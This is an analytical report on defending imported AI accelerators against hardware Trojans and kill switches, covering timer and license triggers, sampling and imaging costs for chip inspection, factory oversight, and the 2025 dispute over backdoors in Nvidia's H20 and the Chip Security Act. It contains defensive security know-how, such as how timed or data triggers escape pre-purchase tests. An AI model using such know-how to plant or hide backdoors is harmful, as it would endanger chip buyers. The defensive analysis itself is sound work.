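Waksman's *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (2014) proposes scrambling data before it reaches a suspect circuit, so that the trigger value never arrives intact. This is easy for a circuit that only stores or moves data, and a buyer can do something similar by encrypting whatever passes through an untrusted drive or network card. But an accelerator has to calculate with its data, and Waksman's scrambling method for circuits that calculate relies on extra circuitry that the chip's designer would have to include.

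A kill switch on a timer needs no message to trigger it, and an accidental timer in server drives shows how long one can go unnoticed. In November 2019 a supplier told the server maker HPE that a firmware defect would make certain drives fail after 32,768 hours of operation, about three years and nine months. Three months later HPE learned that other drives would fail at 40,000 hours. Cisco, which also sold drives with the 40,000-hour defect, traced it to a check that was off by one. Customers who didn't update the firmware in time would lose both the drive and its data.

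Isolation can set off a kill switch if the chip or its software needs regular permission to keep working. Nvidia openly sells software with this requirement, for uses such as sharing a GPU among several virtual machines. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine without a license starts at full speed but slows down after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, CUDA, Nvidia's standard software for running calculations on its GPUs, stops working. Customers can run the license server themselves, but the licenses still come from Nvidia.

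A buyer would quickly discover a 24-hour limit by running a few machines offline, but a hidden two-year limit would probably outlast any test before purchase.

### Comparing the partial remedies

Freezing the firmware keeps out only code added later, and it also preserves accidental defects. HPE's customers, for example, would have lost their drives if they had frozen the firmware.

Setting the server's clock forward during a long trial can expose only triggers that read the date from that clock, and waiting out a 32,768-hour counter would use up most of an accelerator's working life. A buyer can make a trial more useful by keeping the other chips within the conditions tested. For example, if sample chips worked normally on every date up to 2035, the buyer could keep the isolated cluster's clocks from going past 2035.

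Waksman applies similar reasoning to counters. If a circuit has run for a certain time without trouble, cutting its power at shorter intervals should reset any timer before it triggers. A buyer could run sample chips continuously for 60 days and then cut the power to every server once a month. This fails if the count is stored in permanent memory, as it was in the drives. Waksman thinks such memory would be hard to hide in most circuits, but an accelerator's board already has some for firmware.

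If the vendor discloses its source code, Trippel and colleagues' software can look for timers directly. A timer never repeats a value before it goes off, so the software simulates the design and rules out any storage that repeats one. In four small open-source designs, it found all six types of timer the researchers had defined and wrongly flagged less than 1.2 percent of what it checked. This would complement isolation well, because an attacker who can't use a timer has to get a trigger to the chip.

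Spare chips let a buyer resume work after a shutdown, but identical spares may contain the same Trojan. A spare in storage can't receive a shutdown command, and a trigger that counts operating hours won't have advanced. But a trigger set for a date that has passed would disable the spare as soon as the chip received the current date. Spares also lose value as newer chips come out.

StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* reported that drives that entered service together would probably fail together. Buyers can reduce the same risk in AI chips by starting them at different times. If a small group started six months early and ran constantly, it would reach any limit on operating hours first and give the buyer some warning. The warning would be useful only if the buyer had spares or another supplier by then.

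Chips from several suppliers protect better against a shutdown than identical spares do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that if chips vary widely in design, an attacker who defeats one design can attack only a fraction of them. But variety can also make a leak more likely. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 10 percent chance of having put a backdoor in its chips. If a buyer splits its order between them, the chance that both halves contain a backdoor is only 1 percent, but the chance that at least one half does is 19 percent. If every chip can read the same valuable model, one bad supplier is enough to leak it. The buyer would do better to give each supplier's chips different work and different data.

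Different brands may also share parts. Red Hat's *Some OEM SSD Models Manufactured before March, 2020 fail after 40,000 hours* lists Cisco, Dell and HPE among the companies whose servers contained the defective drives, all from SanDisk. A state that bought servers from all three could have lost drives in all of them. Accelerators from rival designers may similarly use memory from the same company or come from the same factory.

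### What isolation gains and costs

Isolation reduces the risk of exfiltration much more than the risk of a kill switch, but it still makes a kill switch less useful by blocking remote commands. A government that can send a command can wait for a crisis or threaten to shut the chips down unless it gets its way. A timer goes off on a date set years earlier, which may fall in peacetime, and it might also disable a friendly country's chips. A trigger hidden in data gives the attacker more control than a timer, but the attacker can't easily predict when an isolated cluster will load a particular file.

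Isolation is most restrictive for a buyer that wants to offer its accelerators as a cloud service. Complete isolation rules out remote customers, and a strict gateway still limits what they can do. The buyer also can't easily use outside cloud services when its own cluster is full.

Isolation also makes vendor support harder. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about five failures a day. The buyer's own engineers would have to diagnose them without giving the vendor remote access, and check any logs before sending them out. Faulty parts could also leak data, because a chip or board may have kept some in permanent memory. A cautious buyer would destroy these parts instead of returning them, and might have to pay for the replacements.

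Auditing would delay patches, and staff would also have to carry them in by hand. A state with enough accelerators could isolate only those that hold its most valuable models and leave the rest connected, though the vendor might then be able to read or disable the connected ones.

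## How many chips to inspect and what it costs

Because imaging a chip destroys it, a buyer has to judge a shipment from a sample. The size of the sample depends mainly on how many chips contain the Trojan. If all of them do, one chip is enough. If only ten in 100,000 do, the buyer has to destroy about a quarter of the shipment to have a good chance of finding one. The laboratory work costs far more than the chips it destroys.

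### The sampling rule

Suppose a share p of the chips contain a Trojan. An inspector picks chips at random and never misses a Trojan in a chip under the microscope. The chance that the first chip is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n chips in a row are clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of chips with the Trojan | Chance with 1 chip inspected | Chance with 100 | Chance with 1,000 | Chips needed for a 95 percent chance |
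|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

For small shares, the number in the last column is close to 3 divided by p. It hardly depends on shipment size, so 299 chips would be enough for a shipment of 20,000 or a million. The formula becomes less accurate when the sample is a large part of the shipment. If ten chips out of 100,000 have the Trojan, the exact number is just under 26,000, because each clean chip the inspector removes makes the altered ones a larger share of the remainder.

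Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from the sampling rate instead. They imagine an international body that oversees the production of security hardware for AI chips and examines one in every 1,000 finished devices in depth. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>), but if the attacker slipped in only ten, the chance would be 1 percent. A 63 percent risk of exposure might deter a government that has a lot to lose. A buyer who wanted a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices would have to inspect three in every 1,000.

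Inspectors can also miss a Trojan in a chip they examine. If they find it with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>. Puschner and colleagues found 7 of the 10 changes on their 28 nm chip. If d is 0.7, an inspector must examine 427 chips instead of 299 when 1 percent are altered, and 42,795 instead of 29,956 when 0.01 percent are.

Ten changes are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives a formula for the lowest rate that a test result supports. By that formula, finding 7 out of 10 shows with 90 percent confidence only that the true rate is above about 49 percent. At 49 percent, the inspector would need to inspect 610 chips. To show a 90 percent rate with the same confidence, a method has to find at least 21 altered transistors without missing any.

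The formula also assumes that misses happen by chance, so that inspecting another chip gives the inspector another chance to find the backdoor. If the attacker used cells that look exactly like the ones they replaced, the inspector will miss them in every chip, so d is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

### Trojans in every chip and Trojans in a few

If the designer put the Trojan in the layout file, every chip made from that file will contain it, including the first one the inspector opens. The difficulty is recognizing it, and opening 300 more chips wouldn't help because they all have the same circuit.

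A dishonest factory might switch to altered masks partway through an order, after the buyer has inspected the early chips. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from NDIA, an American defense-industry association, points out that factories periodically replace worn masks, and an attacker could make the switch then. The paper suggests inspecting one chip from each lot, a group of wafers that go through the factory together.

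A wafer 300 millimeters across has room for about 60 dies the size of an accelerator's, and a lot usually has 25 wafers, so a shipment of 100,000 chips with one such die each would come from at least 67 lots. The buyer would need the vendor's records to know which chip came from which lot, and would have to assume that all the chips in a lot are alike. But *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007) lists determining whether all the chips on even a single wafer are identical among the key technical challenges for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Assuming that chips in a lot are alike is reasonable for altered masks, which print the same pattern across the wafer, but not for chips that somebody swapped afterward.

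An attacker who swaps only a few chips in transit is the hardest to catch by sampling. Sampling is a much better defense against a kill switch than against a leak, because a kill switch has to be in many chips to do much damage. A kill switch in ten chips out of 100,000 would achieve almost nothing, since a cluster of that size loses more chips than that to ordinary faults every day. To disable a tenth of the chips, the attacker has to alter a tenth of them, and then inspecting 29 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. But a leak may need only one altered device in the right place, as Aarne and Petrie note for the theft of a powerful model.

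An attacker who alters only ten chips will want them to end up somewhere useful. Suppose all ten are among 500 chips addressed to an intelligence agency. An inspector who samples only those 500 needs to test about 130 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, instead of nearly 26,000 from the whole shipment. The government could also pool its deliveries and hand out chips at random, so that outsiders couldn't predict where a particular chip would go. Aarne and Petrie propose random allocation for a similar reason, to stop a buyer from collecting a batch it knows to be compromised. In either case the buyer should pick the samples after delivery, because a vendor that knew in advance which chips were going to the laboratory could make sure they were clean.

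Cheap checks on every chip can help a laboratory choose a sample that is more likely to include altered ones. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection* (2026), a paper on screening chips in bulk, notes that laboratories already keep their strongest methods for small samples, high-risk lots and devices that other checks have flagged. If a quick infrared image flagged 1,000 chips out of 100,000, and five of those were altered, the laboratory would need to inspect about 450 of the flagged chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. This works only for changes crude enough to show up in infrared, such as a swapped die.

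### How long an accelerator would take to image

Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 mm² of their 28 nm chip, or about 37 hours per square millimeter. The die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 mm². At that rate, one microscope running day and night would take about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph one layer of it. Photographing one layer of Rubin's two dies would take nearly seven years.

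This could be far too low or far too high, depending on the settings. A single-beam electron microscope builds up a picture one pixel at a time, so the imaging time is roughly:

time = (area ÷ area of one pixel) × time per pixel

Asadi's *Trojan Scanner* lists scan settings from 1 to 100 microseconds per pixel. At 1 microsecond per pixel, scanning an 814 mm² layer would take 94 days with pixels 10 nanometers wide and just over a year with pixels 5 nanometers wide. At 10 microseconds per pixel, the 5-nanometer scan would take more than ten years. Current accelerators have finer features than a 28 nm chip, so the inspector would need smaller pixels. Halving the pixel width quadruples the time, so a scan that took three and a half years would take 14.

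The estimate also covers only the transistor layer. Baker and colleagues cite up to 100 layers for modern chips. Imaging 50 layers at the 28 nm rate would take one microscope about 174 years. The actual time should be shorter, because the upper wiring layers are much coarser and don't need such small pixels.

People would also have to check the software's false alarms. The software raised 360 on the 28 nm chip, which is manageable, but the same rate over 814 mm² would give about 300,000. At one minute each, that is two and a half years of work for one person. The later method that Dorschel and colleagues tried on the same images would cut this by more than two-thirds.

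Microscopes with more beams would make scanning much faster. *Morphomics via Next-generation Electron Microscopy* (2021) describes machines that biologists use to map brain tissue, which scan a sample with 61 or 196 beams at once. If speed rose in proportion to the number of beams, 61 beams would cut the three and a half years to three weeks, and 196 beams would cut it to less than a week. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the machine also spends time moving the sample, and an accelerator die is much harder to prepare than a thin slice of tissue.

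Baker and colleagues list several ways to run the work in parallel. Technicians could strip each of N copies of the chip down to a different layer and photograph all N layers at once. They could photograph the same layer in several chips at once, since they need more than one sample to remove noise. They could also divide a single layer among several beams, or slice the chip and image each piece in a different microscope. All of this requires more equipment and destroys more chips.

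This rough example assumes 50 layers, pixels half as wide as the 28 nm rate implies, and 61-beam microscopes that work perfectly. Each layer would take one machine 83 days. Fifty machines working on 50 chips would finish in 12 weeks, ten machines in about 14 months, and one machine in more than 11 years. A government could therefore get the time down to an acceptable level if it is willing to buy dozens of microscopes.

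Estimates of how many chips reverse engineering uses up vary widely. Asadi estimates that full reverse engineering takes 50 to 100 samples and several months. The head of a company that does this work told NDIA that one to five samples are enough for a 14 nm design. Both could be right, since an experienced contractor already has a recipe for removing the layers. But the company head also had an interest in making the job sound easy.

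### What inspections and research programs have cost

In 2017, NDIA estimated that imaging a chip's layers and comparing them with the layout file would cost $100,000 to $500,000, depending on the manufacturing process and the design's complexity. For a 14 nm die measuring 5 by 5 millimeters, the estimate was about $200,000, or $8,000 per square millimeter. NDIA thought this would often be worth paying for a sensitive defense program.

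At $8,000 per square millimeter, an 814 mm² die would cost about $6.5 million to inspect, but this is a crude estimate. The cost per square millimeter should fall on a large die, because the laboratory has to work out how to strip the chip only once. Finer features, more layers and nine years of inflation all raise the cost. The price also applies only if the inspector has the layout file. Without it, the buyer has to pay for the much slower work of reconstructing the design.

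The best-documented government effort is DARPA's TRUST program, which began in 2007. DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) describes three one-year phases over which contractors had to examine more transistors in less time, find more of the changes and raise fewer false alarms. The program covered dishonest factories, compromised design tools and circuit blocks, and chips that customers configure themselves. DARPA considered the design problem perhaps the hardest, because commercial tools check that a chip does everything in its specification but generally don't check whether it does anything else.

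Wilt and colleagues give the targets for the first phase. For a chip from an untrusted factory, contractors had to detect 90 percent of altered transistors while falsely flagging no more than one in 1,000 clean transistors. They had 480 hours of human and machine time for a chip with 100,000 transistors. For a compromised design, the detection target was 80 percent.

These targets are tiny compared with an AI accelerator. One false alarm per 1,000 transistors would mean 336 million false alarms on a Rubin GPU. Methods have improved a lot since then. Puschner and colleagues' 28 nm chip had far more transistors, and inspecting it took about 40 hours of machine time for just one layer, not counting preparation.

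Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists some of the contracts. Raytheon, which combined the methods, won $11.9 million for the first phase and $10.7 million for each of the next two. The University of Southern California won $13 million to make test chips. These contracts total $46.3 million, and other companies and laboratories also took part. The phases had pass-or-fail targets, so Raytheon's third-phase contract suggests that its earlier results satisfied DARPA, but it doesn't show how far they exceeded the targets.

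A successor program, IRIS, addressed a problem closer to the one an importing state faces. According to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011), it aimed to work out a chip's functions from the chip itself, detect malicious changes, and predict how long the chip would last. USC planned to deliver about ten test designs in three years. Its first contract for them was worth $6.6 million, so even a practice chip with a known Trojan cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

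### Comparing the cost with a large purchase

Suppose a state buys 100,000 accelerators at an illustrative round price of $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. The table applies the 2017 prices to a chip with one 814 mm² die. The row for a small security component uses the lowest price in NDIA's range, $100,000 per chip.

| Plan | Laboratory cost | Share of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| One complete die | $6.5 million | 0.2% |
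| One die from each of 67 lots | $436 million | 15% |
| 299 dies, to find a Trojan in 1% of chips | $1.9 billion | 65% |
| 29,956 dies, to find one in 0.01% of chips | $195 billion | 6,500% |
| A small security component in 299 chips | $30 million | 1% |

The destroyed chips add little to the total cost. The 299 destroyed in the third plan would be worth about $9 million. A laboratory would surely charge less per die to inspect hundreds of identical ones, but even with a 90 percent discount, the fourth plan would still cost more than six times the price of the chips.

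As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that AI developers would accept extra costs for security hardware of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent if leaders strongly support it. By that standard, a buyer could easily afford to inspect a few complete dies. Only a determined government would pay to inspect one from every lot, and searching for a handful of altered chips would cost too much.

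A large buyer might do better to build its own laboratory. Britain employed about forty specialists to examine Huawei's equipment. A staff of forty would cost $8 million a year, assuming $200,000 each, plus the cost of microscopes. The known TRUST contracts total about 1.5 percent of the $3 billion purchase, so a state making that purchase could also afford its own research program.

Time may be a bigger constraint than money. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its launch. A buyer who stored the chips for a year during inspection would lose about a quarter to more than a third of that time. On a $3 billion purchase, the delay would waste roughly $800 million to $1.1 billion, more than the cost of inspecting a die from every lot. Most buyers would therefore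 start using the chips straight away, perhaps in an isolated cluster, and accept that inspectors might find a problem only after the chips were in use.

Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, and each one needs a new inspection because a clean result for the last generation is weak evidence about the next. Wilt and colleagues argue that past good performance can't establish trust, because an attacker may leave one design alone and alter another. If the new chip uses the same manufacturing process, inspectors can reuse some of their earlier work, such as the pictures of standard cells and the recipe for stripping the layers.

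The design is the same for every customer, so several countries could share the cost of one careful examination of it, if they trusted one another's laboratories. They can't share the search for altered chips in the same way, because a clean sample from one country's shipment is only weak evidence that another's is clean.

### Watching the factory

A buyer could try to prevent tampering during manufacture instead of searching for it afterward. Baker and colleagues list overseeing manufacturing as an alternative or addition to imaging a random sample, and describe both as technically ambitious.

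Aarne and Petrie describe possible oversight of a security processor that rival states all have to trust. Each major bloc would keep a representative in every facility, which would also have security cameras and strict access controls. The factory's machines might be locked so that printing a different design required an international official's approval. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chips would be assigned to testing sites at random. Finished devices would travel in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

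The direct cost of stationing observers at the factories looks low compared with imaging. Keeping one observer on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so ten factories would need 50, or $10 million a year at $200,000 each. Imaging two complete dies would cost more than that, and the observers would cover every chip the factories made rather than a sample.

Observers can't see a Trojan by looking at a wafer, though, so they would also have to check the data that goes into the masks. NDIA explains that a factory legitimately changes the customer's layout file before making masks, for example to correct for the way light bends. The observers would have to tell these changes from malicious ones. The factory's existing mask inspections would help somewhat, because an attacker who altered a mask directly would probably need accomplices to get it past them.

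The US Department of Defense is exploring a version that relies more on data than on observers. The *MQA Report* describes collecting measurements at each step of design and production to show that nothing unexpected happened. Chip companies and their factories already do this for quality control and to protect their designs, so much of the data exists. The department is testing this approach with a commercial factory on a chip for military GPS receivers.

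An importing state would find either approach hard to arrange. The department is the customer for its GPS chip and can write its demands into the contract. A state buying from a rival would need permission from the vendor, the factory and the government of the factory's host country, often a third country. The factory also makes chips for other companies, which won't want foreign officials near their designs. Watching the factory also wouldn't reveal or prevent a Trojan already in the file the designer sent there.

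### Checking only a small component

Inspecting only the part of the chip that matters most for security also saves money. At the 28 nm rate, a one-square-millimeter component would take about 37 hours per layer, compared with three and a half years per layer for the whole chip. That makes it practical to check hundreds of chips, as in the last row of the table.

Petrie and Aarne propose using a separate processor to monitor how an accelerator is used. They argue that a small, simple processor with a public design would be much easier to audit than a whole accelerator, and that auditors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to build the processor from FPGAs, whose regular structure may make unexpected changes easier to spot.

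The processor would be most useful if everything entering or leaving the accelerator had to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne think replacing the network card might achieve this without requiring trust in the accelerator's internals. They also think a company other than the accelerator's vendor might be able to build the replacement. An importing state could use an inspected card to block many leaks from an uninspected GPU, but the card couldn't stop a kill switch inside the GPU.

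Building the processor into the accelerator would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that vendors would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and a rival's vendor might not want to add it.

### Spreading the money across several checks

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to protect chips from design through manufacture in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that no single technique is enough. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also suggest having neutral third parties carry out verification, and sharing data in ways that don't reveal companies' secrets.

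A budget of 2 percent of the $3 billion purchase would be $60 million. That could pay for inspecting three complete dies from different lots ($20 million), inspecting a small security component in 299 chips ($30 million), and employing a staff of 40 to examine boards and firmware for a year ($8 million). The buyer would follow Ilhan and colleagues' advice and take most of the 299 chips from the group meant for its most sensitive work.

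Combining several checks may catch fewer Trojans than their separate detection rates suggest. If two methods each catch 70 percent of Trojans and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91 percent, but if both miss the same Trojans, the combined rate stays at 70 percent. Wilt and colleagues warn that assuming independence can overstate the combined result. Buyers who have already photographed the transistors would therefore get more for their money by checking the wiring or firmware than by photographing the transistors again with a similar microscope.

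The buyer should also divide the budget according to whom they suspect. If they mainly suspect the factory or someone in transit, more samples are worth paying for. If they mainly suspect the designer, one or two well-imaged chips are enough, and the rest of the money should go to people who can work out what the circuits are for.

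## The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain whether someone abroad could track the company's H20 accelerators or switch them off. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker relative of its H100, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale anyway in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold chips, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. The US government let sales resume in July, and the Chinese regulator made its demand about two weeks later.

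### What the regulator claimed

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, and told it to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator wrote that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, but it did not say what they were or who had found them. It added that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and it cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

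Nvidia could use a technology that is mature, but that doesn't mean the H20 contains it. The regulator came closest to claiming that it does when it referred to backdoors in the H20. It described no test, circuit or code to support this, so engineers had nothing specific to check.

A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs puts the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. By comparison, Nvidia had just ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times. A formal cybersecurity review was a more serious threat. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after it began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

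Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden signals, for example by turning on cameras and microphones. The H20 has no camera or microphone, so this was a general warning about foreign technology. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems, and advised monitoring for abnormal network traffic.

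State media continued to press Nvidia. On August 1 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on the company to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. On August 10 Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that the H20 could have a hardware backdoor that allows remote shutdown. Any complex chip could, in principle, contain such a backdoor.

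The columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data, so a backdoor is technically possible. Encryption alone isn't evidence of a backdoor. Some IT experts thought Nvidia could use its management software to locate chips by serial number. That software runs on the owner's servers, so the owner can monitor and block its traffic.

After the summons, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. Parameter, an investment-news site, later reported that officials had blocked technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. But a government can restrict purchases on suspicion alone, so the restrictions aren't evidence that its engineers found a backdoor. To show that one exists, the regulator would have to publish enough detail for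 an engineer elsewhere to find the same circuit or code in another H20.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia said on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed at least as much to Washington as to Beijing. Some American policymakers wanted kill switches in GPUs, and Nvidia argued that adding them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors."

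Nvidia's main example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted messages but let the government get the keys. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and users lost confidence in it. This is good evidence that deliberate backdoors are dangerous, but it does little to show whether the H20 has one. The government had announced the Clipper chip's backdoor, so researchers knew what to examine.

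Nvidia also rejected a comparison between kill switches and the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. It argued that the phone features are optional software controlled by the user, whereas a kill switch in a chip is permanent. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

That argument is stronger against a kill switch in the circuitry than against one in firmware. Nvidia denied that its chips had either, but its denial couldn't rule out a switch in firmware it might sign later.

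### What the Chip Security Act would require

The proposal behind the regulator's complaint was the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on May 8. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location or tampered with.

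Beyond its provisions on location, the bill would give the department a year to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If it found any of the measures appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the bill as deferring more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

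Before the House bill appeared, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, had told Reuters that he wanted rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting. He said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The regulator may have had remarks like these in mind when it cited American experts. A week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

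China had some basis for saying that Washington was considering remote controls. But as of July 2025 the bill had not advanced since its introduction, and its passage about changing how chips work concerned illegally acquired chips, whereas Chinese companies were buying the H20 with American permission.

Lawmakers have since softened the text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Under a June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the department has a year to require a reliable way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. This version drops the study of ways to modify chips. The department can't read it as an instruction to require a kill switch, a geofence (which limits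 where a chip will work) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

In this version, a company might be able to comply without the chip sending any signal, because audits at the customer's site and regular declarations by a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for both count as security mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that the inspections only have to be "periodic", which would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

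The bill had not become law by December 4, 2026, but it was close. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed it and two other chip bills the day before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval leaders needed to attach the three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days. One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so much of the argument about tracking now concerns chips that Chinese companies couldn't legally buy under that ban.

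### Locating a chip and switching it off

The regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, but they need different functions. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. TechSpot quotes Tim Fist, a former engineer, as saying this method could show which country a chip is in.

The calculation relies on the speed of light. A signal covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows at most 100 kilometers between the server and the chip:

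maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A slow network can delay the reply, but nothing can make the signal travel faster, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near an approved server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled. The check is less useful near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border.

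The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. Remote shutdown requires a separate function, not needed for the reply, that makes the chip stop working when it receives a command or fails to receive permission.

Rep. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). If the license depended on location, a failed location check or isolating the data center could leave the chip unusable.

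### Nvidia's tracking software

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was impossible to find AI chips after their sale, according to Asia Times. That December the company announced monitoring software, later named Fleet Intelligence, which it described as opt-in. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026, is free, and also monitors the health and integrity of GPUs.

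On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, as cited in Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026).

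Nvidia has announced Fleet Intelligence and customers know they are running it, so it isn't a hidden backdoor. Locating a GPU also doesn't let Nvidia disable it. But in 2025 the company defended such software partly on the grounds that it was optional, and some foreign customers are now required to use it.

Two weeks earlier, MIT Technology Review had reported that Nvidia privately told Foster it could do what the Chip Security Act required. Foster recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

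Foster was describing what Nvidia could build to satisfy a bill, so even if he remembers the conversations perfectly, they don't show that the company can find the H20s already in China. It was already fairly well known that Nvidia could build such software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling location software "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already work on the H100. Foster's account is more awkward for the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member. Newsroom America reports that in March 2026 the association opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

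### How convincing each side is

The regulator can argue that it has reason to worry about a backdoor even if it hasn't found one. Nvidia is subject to American law, members of Congress have openly discussed disabling chips, and Chinese buyers can't fully inspect the firmware that would disable them. US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some AI server shipments. Nvidia's 2025 promise couldn't bind Congress, and by late 2026 the company was helping the US government track chips in other countries.

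Nvidia has a lot to lose from a backdoor. China accounted for about 13 percent of its revenue in the year before the summons, according to Quartz. Discovery of a backdoor aimed at Chinese customers would have put the other 87 percent at risk too, because every other foreign government would have wondered about its own chips. A backdoor would also have been hard to keep secret, since many engineers would probably have had to keep quiet about it and security researchers around the world take Nvidia's products apart.

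This makes it unlikely that Nvidia would choose to add a kill switch, but it is less reassuring about one added under a secret government order or by a single disloyal employee. Researchers can also overlook undocumented functions for years, as they did with those in chips from Actel, Fudan and Apple.

Both sides could have been right, because they were partly arguing about different periods. Nvidia described what its chips contained in 2025, while the Chinese complaint also concerned what American law might make the company add later.

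### Security or trade policy

Many observers suspected that the accusation was really about trade. The summons came two days after American and Chinese negotiators finished talks in Sweden and Reuters reported the order for 300,000 chips. US officials had also insulted the product. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said the United States wanted China to stay "addicted" to American technology and had described the H20 as far from Nvidia's best. According to Geopolitechs, these remarks greatly increased Chinese skepticism about the chip.

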